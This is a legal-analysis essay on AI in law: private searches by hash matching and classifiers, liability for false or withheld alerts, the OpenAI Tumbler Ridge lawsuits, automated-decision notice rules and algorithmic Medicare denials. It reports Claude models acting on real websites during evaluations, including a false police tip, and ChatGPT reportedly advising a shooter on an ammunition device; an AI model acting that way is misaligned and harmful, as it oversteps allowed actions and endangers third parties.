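The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search that a company carries out for its own reasons, because the search is not state action. Courts treat a company's search as the government's if the government compelled it or was sufficiently involved in it. Many appeals courts ask whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own interests. Providers usually count as private under this test, since they have business reasons to keep illegal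 images off their services. A provider's search would probably count as the government's if a statute made scanning compulsory, or if a detective asked the provider to scan a particular customer's account.

After a private search, the police may generally look again at what the private party has already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery company employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to reopen the parcel, because they were virtually certain to learn nothing more than the employees had told them.

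This rule is harder to apply when no employee has looked at the file. Providers commonly find illegal images by hash matching. A hash is a string of characters that software calculates from a file, and identical files produce the same one. The provider compares the hashes of customers' files with those of images that people have already identified as illegal. It can report a match without anyone opening the customer's copy. The question is then whether a police officer who opens the file has merely repeated the provider's search.

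In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four images. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or agent and that its search went further than AOL's. The court did not decide the hardest part of this question, whether NCMEC could have opened the matched image alone.

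In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed a detective to open two files that Google's system had matched without first getting a warrant. The court concluded that a hash match made the files' contents virtually certain, and stressed that Miller had not challenged the technology's reliability. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because the agent who opened four matched files learned exactly what they showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. Someone at Google had once viewed identical images, but nobody there had opened Wilson's files. A California state court had already upheld the search of the same four files in a separate prosecution of Wilson.

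In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth Circuit that the police needed a warrant. But it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, and Maher lost his appeal.

*Wilson* and *Maher* seem more convincing. A hash match is excellent evidence of what a file contains. That gives a judge good reason to issue a warrant quickly, but it does not follow that the police can do without one. Requiring a warrant would also be a small burden on the police, since the match would nearly always provide probable cause.

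The case for a warrant is much stronger when a model judges content that nobody has seen before. A hash match connects a customer's file to an image that a person has examined. A classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories, estimates whether a new image resembles illegal ones. That estimate lacks the virtual certainty that the court relied on in *Miller*. The base-rate problem also returns, because the model may scan billions of lawful photographs to find a few illegal ones.

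The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the image, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and found no crime. The software may have described the picture accurately, but the picture did not show why the father took it.

Conversations are harder still, because a language model that flags a chat as a murder plan has to distinguish a threat from a joke, a short story or a question about a television plot. If an employee reads the conversation before reporting it, the police can generally read the same passages without a warrant. If the company sends it unread, *Wilson* and *Maher* suggest that the police need a warrant, unless the danger is so immediate that an emergency exception applies. A judge considering a warrant application should ask how many of the model's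 earlier alerts were right.

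## Who answers for a false alert, or for one never sent?

Excluding evidence does not compensate someone harmed by a false alert. That person has to sue whoever sent it, which is difficult in the United States because the law protects people who report suspected crimes. The law also seldom penalises people who fail to report them. A company whose model flags a possible threat therefore takes little legal risk whether or not it calls the police, although lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada could change that.

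### When a false alert becomes a legal injury

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer checked his credit with TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. The report included a warning that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of people businesses may not deal with, including terrorists and drug traffickers. Ramirez was not on the list, but the dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) explains that TransUnion attached a "potential match" alert to the file of anyone whose name matched. Its software compared only first and last names and ignored dates of birth.

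Federal law requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people in the same position, himself included, and won at trial. But in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could seek damages in federal court over the alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no business had received it.

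The Constitution limits federal courts to claimants with a concrete injury. To decide whether the alerts had caused one, the U.S. Supreme Court looked for an older legal wrong that they resembled, and chose defamation. It found a "close relationship" for the 1,853 people whose alerts had been sent to others. Defamation requires that a statement be communicated to someone else, and as JD Supra notes, the other alerts never were. The Court compared those to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. TransUnion also argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court thought that being labelled a potential terrorist was harmful enough.

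The ruling greatly reduces what a careless company might have to pay. The appeals court had approved about $40 million for the whole class, or roughly $4,900 each. At that rate, 1,853 people would receive about $9 million. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that TransUnion had broken a duty it owed to each person. He also pointed out that the ruling applies only to federal courts, so the rest of the class might still sue in state court.

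In the welfare case, a false fraud flag that stays in the agency's database probably gives the welfare recipient no claim for damages in federal court. Sending it to the agency's own fraud unit may not change this. The Court said in a footnote that many American courts did not traditionally treat disclosure within a company as publication, and that somebody generally has to read a document, not merely process it, for it to count as published. An alert to an outside police officer would normally count as publication. If the alert goes straight to a bank's software, which freezes the welfare recipient's account, perhaps nobody has read it, but losing access to her money is itself a concrete injury.

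### Claims against the sender

A concrete injury gets the claimant into court, but she also needs a legal claim. Credit reporting law often won't provide one, because it covers companies that compile information about consumers for decisions such as lending and hiring, not companies that use cameras to detect guns. Where the law does apply, it blocks most defamation and negligence claims over a credit report unless the company acted with malice or meant to cause harm.

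A false accusation of crime is a classic case of defamation. But most states protect people who report suspected crimes to the police unless they knew the report was false or were reckless about whether it was true. California's protection was absolute until 2021, when the state removed it for knowingly false and reckless reports. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), bank staff wrongly suspected that a customer's cheque was counterfeit and called the police, who handcuffed her. The California Supreme Court held that the law absolutely protected the bank's report.

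These tests depend on what the reporter knew. The law doesn't treat software as knowing anything, so a court would have to ask what the people running the system knew. A company that keeps sending alerts after learning that most are wrong might be reckless. One that has never measured its error rate has a better defence, unless it deliberately avoided learning it. This gives companies some reason not to test their systems.

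A negligence claim doesn't require proof that the person who made a report knew it was false. But many state courts reject negligence claims against people who honestly but carelessly report the wrong person. The courts worry that witnesses would otherwise hesitate to call the police. The crime of false reporting generally requires knowing that the report is false.

Banks have especially strong protection. Federal law requires them to report suspicious transactions, usually those of $5,000 or more, and forbids them to tell the customer. It also protects them from liability to anyone for the report. The federal appeals courts in Boston and New York have held that this protection applies even if the bank acted in bad faith, while the one in Atlanta requires a good-faith suspicion. A customer whom a bank's model wrongly flags may never find out, and if she did and sued over the report, she would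 probably lose. The protection does not extend to everything else the bank might do to her, such as wrongly withholding her money.

Immunity from liability for mistaken reports makes good sense for a bank clerk who calls the police twice in a career, but less for a company whose system sends thousands of alerts a year, because the company can measure how many are wrong and adjust the system. Legislatures could keep the immunity but require companies that automate their alerts to test their systems regularly.

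### A snack bag and a false tip

In October 2025, an AI system at a high school near Baltimore misidentified a student's empty crisp packet as a gun. BBC News reported that the school district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called the county police. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old. Omnilert, the supplier, said the process had worked as intended.

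The boy could easily show a concrete injury, but he would have to decide whom to sue. Omnilert could argue that it designed the system for people to check the alerts, that they did check this one, and that the school then acted on an alert it had already cancelled. That defence is fairly strong, but weaker if the software made a cancellation easy to miss. A defamation claim would be weak, because the principal seems to have honestly believed there might be a gun. The boy's best claim is probably negligence against the school authorities for failing to make sure a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert, although special rules often limit claims against public bodies.

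The second false alert came from a model developer's own testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

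Even if the law treats the tip as Anthropic's own, it is hard to find a claim that would succeed. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to offer the police information about an offence when you know you have none, but a person must have known, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic did. The city might seek compensation for wasted police time, but many American courts do not let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from someone whose carelessness made them necessary. If a tip like this named an innocent man, he could sue for defamation, but he would have to show that somebody had read it. He would have a much stronger case if detectives had believed the tip and questioned his employer.

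Anthropic was right that the direct harm was small. But it was lucky that the tip was labelled spam. A more plausible tip could have sent detectives after the wrong person for two months before anyone corrected the mistake.

### Why silence is usually lawful

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from harm they did not cause. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man urged a business visitor to jump into a water-filled trench and then watched him drown. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the man had no legal duty to rescue the visitor. Judges have defended this rule on the grounds that it protects personal freedom and that it is hard to decide which of many bystanders should have acted.

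Exceptions apply to people who helped create the danger, who began to help and did so carelessly, or who have a special relationship to the victim or the attacker. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known case involving a special relationship. Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff, and asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her about two months later.

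The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone. That could mean warning the person, calling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that patients need privacy, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, it refused to extend the duty to a threat against an unidentified child in a neighbourhood. California's legislature has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Some states impose a broader duty, and Texas refused to adopt any such duty.

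Statutes also create duties to report. Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and protects them from liability if they report in good faith. A large online provider that deliberately fails to report child sexual abuse material it knows about can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. No general federal statute requires providers to report a user who seems to be planning a murder.

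European law is stricter. Under section 138 of Germany's criminal code, someone who receives credible information about a planned murder and fails to report it in time can go to prison. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A chatbot company that stores users' conversations may well count as a hosting service, but the Act does not mention chatbots.

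### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. According to the Wall Street Journal, an automated system had flagged her messages about gun violence, and some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company concluded that she did not pose a credible and imminent risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

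In September, school staff and students filed 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, joining seven by victims' families already before a federal court in California (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The premier of British Columbia blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then filed its own suit, which asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Some claimants allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

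The families can compare OpenAI to the therapist in *Tarasoff*, because its staff had read the user's alarming messages and thought them serious enough for a ban. But OpenAI was not treating her and could control only her account. Under California's rules, the families might also need to show that she had threatened identifiable people. A threat against her own school might be enough, but general talk about shootings probably would not be.

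They may do better by arguing that ChatGPT helped create the danger, since the rule that protects silent bystanders does not protect someone who encouraged or assisted an attack. Mother Jones reported, according to the Canadian Press, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made and later advised her on improving it. The judge has already called ChatGPT's responses a "central issue". OpenAI faces a similar combination of claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

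Causation is a further problem. The police said after the attack that they had visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns that they later returned. The province can argue that a call would have given officers information they lacked. OpenAI can reply that the police already knew a lot about her and that nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Both arguments are plausible, and the answer may depend on what was in the messages.

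OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (motions quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument about convenience is reasonable, but the choice of court also makes a large difference to the damages available. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000, and British Columbia's wrongful death law does not compensate families for grief. California has no such cap in ordinary cases and allows compensation for the loss of a child's companionship. The province's decision to sue in California weakens OpenAI's claim that it is defending British Columbia's interests.

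The provincial attorney general complained in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request to keep all of it sealed and ordered that it be released on 8 December, except for some material such as advice on weapons and explosives. As of 5 December, the court had apparently not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty to call the police.

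Her ruling also matters for future reports because she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had relied on the Act, which limits when providers may disclose users' messages. Even where the Act applies, it lets a provider disclose messages to a government body in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This covers only American government bodies, so a cautious company might have contacted the FBI instead of the Canadian police. Privacy law would therefore not have been a good reason to stay silent if OpenAI had believed that an attack was imminent.

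### Should AI companies have to report threats?

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a federal government proposal introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Act. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* confirms that it would cover AI chatbots as well as social media. The bill includes crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that companies would also have to describe any protocols they have for reporting serious risks to the police, and disclose how often they do so. On that summary, the bill would not require companies to report a particular user.

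British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill has not become law. The minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a parliamentary committee in late November or early December, at a hearing described in MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that he is open to amendments.

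The case for a duty to report is that the company is sometimes the only one that knows about a threat, and a phone call is a small burden when lives are at stake. Banning a user protects the company's service but not the people that user might attack, and Van Rootselaar got round her ban by opening another account.

Opponents of the bill worry about privacy. One, in an Epoch Times opinion article, objects that chatbot companies would become intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and someone with violent thoughts may stop looking for help if she expects a police visit. There is some evidence of this effect with therapists. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn people were associated with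 about 5% more homicides. Few killers are in therapy, so the size of the increase is surprising, and other differences between the states may explain some of it. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a duty to report would automatically save lives.

Companies might also report far too many people, especially if the law penalises them for failing to report but protects them when a report is wrong. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million if it fails to report a real attacker, and each report costs it $500 in staff time. If it faces no liability for false reports, it saves money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If each false report also cost it an average of $5,000 in compensation, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,800. Most of the people reported would still be harmless, but the company would have much more reason to check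 before reporting them.

Banks already work under similar incentives, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 study of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group, a median of about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of useful reports is probably higher. Even so, a police force that receives thousands of weak tips about chatbot users could easily miss a good one.

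Many online providers choose to scan for child sexual abuse material even though they must report what they find. This weakens the objection that a duty that covers only what a company knows might discourage it from looking.

A narrow duty to report seems better than a broad one or none. It could apply once an employee has reviewed the messages and concluded that the user credibly threatens serious violence, and it could protect the company from liability unless its report was reckless. That would spare most users a police visit over a joke or a short story. But it might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI's staff did conclude that the threat was not credible and imminent. A law that did not require the threat to be imminent would be more likely to cover that case, but it would also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone.

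## What must private firms do when an AI system refuses someone?

When a US bank refuses a loan, the applicant's rights come from statutes and contracts. The Constitution rarely applies, because the bank's refusal is not state action. The statutes vary by industry. Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and health insurers face rules about who may refuse to cover treatment. A few states have begun to regulate automated decisions more generally, as the European Union already does.

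Most of these duties apply even when the refusal was correct. A lender that turns down someone who plainly can't afford the loan must still tell her why. She may be the only person who can spot a mistake, which is much the same reason as for government notices. A more accurate system should lead to fewer corrections and successful appeals, but the firm must still send notices and keep records.

### What triggers the duties

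Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant when it takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for lenders, insurers and employers that rely on a report from a credit reporting agency.

Under newer laws, a firm's duties depend on how much the software contributed to the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The technology must "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If a loan officer weighs a score alongside four other factors and the score changes her decision, the Act applies, however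 carefully she considered the other four. But the Act excludes fraud prevention, so a bank that freezes an account because of a fraud model may owe the customer nothing under it.

California's privacy regulator set a higher threshold in rules it completed in 2025, which apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A firm falls outside the rules if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A bank whose loan officer does this would therefore fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's. Firms that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules probably matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

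In the EU, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to any industry, and the SCHUFA ruling extended them to some scores that other firms rely on. The AI Act will add duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and pricing health insurance. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### What Colorado gave up

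Colorado's Act replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. The earlier version required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. The new Act drops these duties and relies on notices and individual rights.

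Lawyers disagree about how far Colorado has scaled back its AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) calls the new law's scope significantly narrower. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that the old law exempted many banks and applied only if AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. That test is probably harder to meet than the new one. The new Act therefore seems to cover more lending decisions but require less of lenders.

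The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 Act in federal court, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the court's order to 27 April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and protects firms from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. In May, xAI signalled that it would file a new request against the replacement.

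### Notice and reasons

Colorado will require firms to tell people about the technology before using it, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. That notice is of limited use to someone who needs a loan and has no other lender. California's advance notice is more useful because people can often opt out of the automated decision. A firm need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the result, and some hiring and admissions decisions are also exempt from the opt-out requirement.

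An American lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it is not enough for the lender to say that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low.

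Suppose a lender requires 640 points and its model gives an applicant 610. To find the principal reasons for refusing her, the lender could replace her figures, one at a time, with those of a typical successful applicant. If her score rises by 40 points with lower debts, 25 without a recent missed payment and 5 with a longer job history, the principal reasons are her debts and the missed payment. This method gives her reasons she can check, although the results depend on which applicant counts as typical, and it can miss factors that matter only in combination.

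The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse vague reasons, and that they could not simply choose the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which a court would apply with or without the Bureau's guidance.

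Colorado's new Act, unlike the 2024 Act, does not expressly require firms to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Within 30 days of the decision, a firm must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and explain how to find out which system it used and what kinds of personal data the system processed. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules could fill some of the gap. Lenders may rely on their federal notice if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

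European law requires the most of private firms. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complicated formula, which she couldn't understand, nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

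The credit agency said its method was a trade secret. The Court held that the agency must then show the disputed information to the regulator or a judge, who would decide how much the customer could see. This is a better compromise than letting the firm decide, and it means that an Austrian customer may learn more about a credit assessment for a €10 phone contract than Eric Loomis did about a score used in sentencing him.

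### Correction and human review

A reason is most useful if the person can act on it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who disputes an item in her credit report can require the agency to investigate, usually within 30 days, and to correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. This helps if the report lists another person's unpaid debt, but it doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider her application.

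Colorado's Act will let a person who receives an adverse decision have inaccurate personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider. A loan applicant could have a wrong salary corrected, but not a prediction that she has a 30% chance of defaulting, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. That exclusion is reasonable, since a prediction isn't wrong merely because she disagrees with it. The human reviewer can still decide that the lender should not have relied on the prediction.

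Colorado requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and know the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". A doctor who spent a second on each refusal, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would fail this test. But the firm has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act does not define that phrase. A lender might argue that an hour of an employee's time is unreasonable for a $300 loan.

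Unlike the GDPR, US credit law gives applicants no general right to human review, so a lender can let a model refuse an application without human involvement, provided the lender explains why. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Records and enforcement

Florida's Medicaid software deleted the calculation that ended people's coverage. A private firm that updates a model without keeping track of the old version could likewise be unable to reproduce a score, even if it kept every notice it sent. US lenders generally have to keep consumer application records for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Colorado will require firms to keep records for three years on every decision its Act covers, including approvals. Firms must keep the records needed to show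 compliance with that Act, which may include the system's version number and a log of changes. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Some of these duties are much easier to enforce than others. A loan applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. Most courts do not let individuals sue over a missing notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but individuals can sue a consumer reporting agency that ignores a dispute. In the EU, people can go to court themselves or complain to a data protection regulator, which can impose heavy fines.

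Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's notice, correction, review and record-keeping duties. Until 2030, before acting on a violation that can be fixed, he must generally give the firm 60 days to fix it, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers most of the state's lenders, landlords and large employers. California also leaves enforcement of its rules to public authorities.

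A person who was correctly refused a loan may have no remedy if the lender fails to give her the required notice of its reasons. After *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a federal court may ask how the missing notice harmed her if she would not have got the loan anyway. She could reply that knowing the reasons would have helped her apply successfully elsewhere. If she cannot show a harm of this kind, enforcement may depend on a regulator.

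### Who may refuse medical treatment?

Health insurance has stricter rules, but general AI laws often exempt it. Colorado's Act exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers, from nearly all of its duties, except in employment decisions.

The clearest rules apply to Medicare Advantage. Its insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so they keep more money when they approve less care. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* describes a 2023 federal rule meant to counter this incentive. An insurer must base a decision about medical necessity on the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, and must publish any internal criteria it uses. A doctor or other appropriate health professional must review a refusal before the insurer issues it.

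Federal guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use algorithms to help decide coverage, but they must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances rather than on a larger data set. Suppose a model predicts that patients of a certain age with a broken hip need 17 days in a nursing facility. The insurer may use that figure to plan, but it may not stop paying on day 17 without considering whether this patient can walk yet.

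Several states have similar rules for the insurers they regulate. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. Most of these laws cover only medical judgements, so they may not apply if software refuses a claim on the grounds that the policy excludes the treatment, even if the software misread the policy.

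State insurance laws also do not cover most people with insurance through an employer. Many employers pay claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and a federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally shields these plans from state insurance law. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of refused claims, but KFF notes that regulators have not explained what this means for AI. A patient who wins under ERISA can usually recover the benefit that the plan refused, but not compensation for becoming sicker without it.

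Congress could also remove some of the state protections. The Trump administration has asked it to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection. A rule that only a doctor may refuse treatment could be classed as either an AI law or general consumer protection, particularly if it never mentions AI.

### How often appeals succeed

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, about 6.4% of the total, according to KFF figures that Ziegler cites. Patients appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals each year from 2019 to 2023. The refusals that patients appeal are not a representative sample, and Ziegler notes that some patients may win because they supply information the insurer lacked the first time.

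Federal inspectors made a better estimate of the error rate by having doctors and coverage experts examine a sample of refusals from 2019. They estimated that 13% of refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, insurers would have wrongly refused about 416,000 requests. They reversed roughly 300,000 refusals on appeal. Even if all of those had been wrong from the start, more than 100,000 wrong refusals would have stood. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that appeals can correct many errors and still leave many people wrongly refused.

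The appeals process is fairly generous. When an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary and the patient appeals, a different doctor at the insurer must reconsider. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. But someone recovering from a stroke may not know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 35% of people on Medicare were unsure whether they had a right to appeal, and another 7% thought they had none.

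### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The main court case about these refusals concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's managers reportedly wanted staff to follow its predictions to within 1%. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care.

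One plaintiff, Carol Clemens, entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth decided to stop paying after ten days, when she still couldn't eat solid food or walk unaided. She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. They base this on how often patients win appeals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it is wrong in refusals that nobody appealed.

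No court has decided whether these allegations are true, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth breached its contracts and the duty of good faith that the law implies into them. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could argue that it broke this promise by using AI. The case therefore depends on wording that the company chose, and other insurers might respond by promising less.

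The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs its documents about nH Predict and the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, along with records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how long care should last. UnitedHealth need not disclose the source code or the underlying data. This limit is sensible in a contract case because pay and performance records, unlike the code, could show whether doctors were free to disagree with the algorithm.

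One of the plaintiffs' theories, set out in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), is that members overpaid for their insurance because of UnitedHealth's conduct. Under this theory, the plaintiffs would not have to show that each refusal was medically wrong. A patient who was correctly refused might still have paid for a doctor's decision that she didn't get. In its defence, UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence on 1 September. The judge did not decide whether the defence is valid.

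A trial is still a long way off. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case was expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, because in September the judge extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others.

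### Are the duties worth their cost?

Businesses object that these duties are expensive, and Colorado's governor complained when he signed the 2024 Act that it created a "complex compliance regime". Impact assessments for every system can cost a lot, but individual review may not. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, 2% of the refused applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour of an employee's time at $60 an hour. The lender would spend $60,000 a year, or 60 cents per refusal. If half of the refused applicants asked, the cost would rise to $15 per refusal.

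Review costs little in this example only because so few people ask for it, and critics can fairly object that a right hardly anyone uses protects few people. Clearer refusal letters should help more people appeal, since confusing ones discourage them. Stanford Health Policy suggests that AI could also draft appeals and identify the refusals most likely to be overturned. Insurers might then receive far more appeals, including weak ones, but they would have a stronger reason to get the first decision right.

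Another objection is that firms can comply on paper without treating anyone better. Ziegler points out that nearly all Medicare Advantage insurers say a human already reviews their refusals, so requiring human review may change little. She argues that federal regulators have confused better procedures with better results. She has a point, but a required procedure can still expose bad practice. If an insurer must have a doctor review each refusal, its records of who reviewed each case and for how long can become evidence against it.

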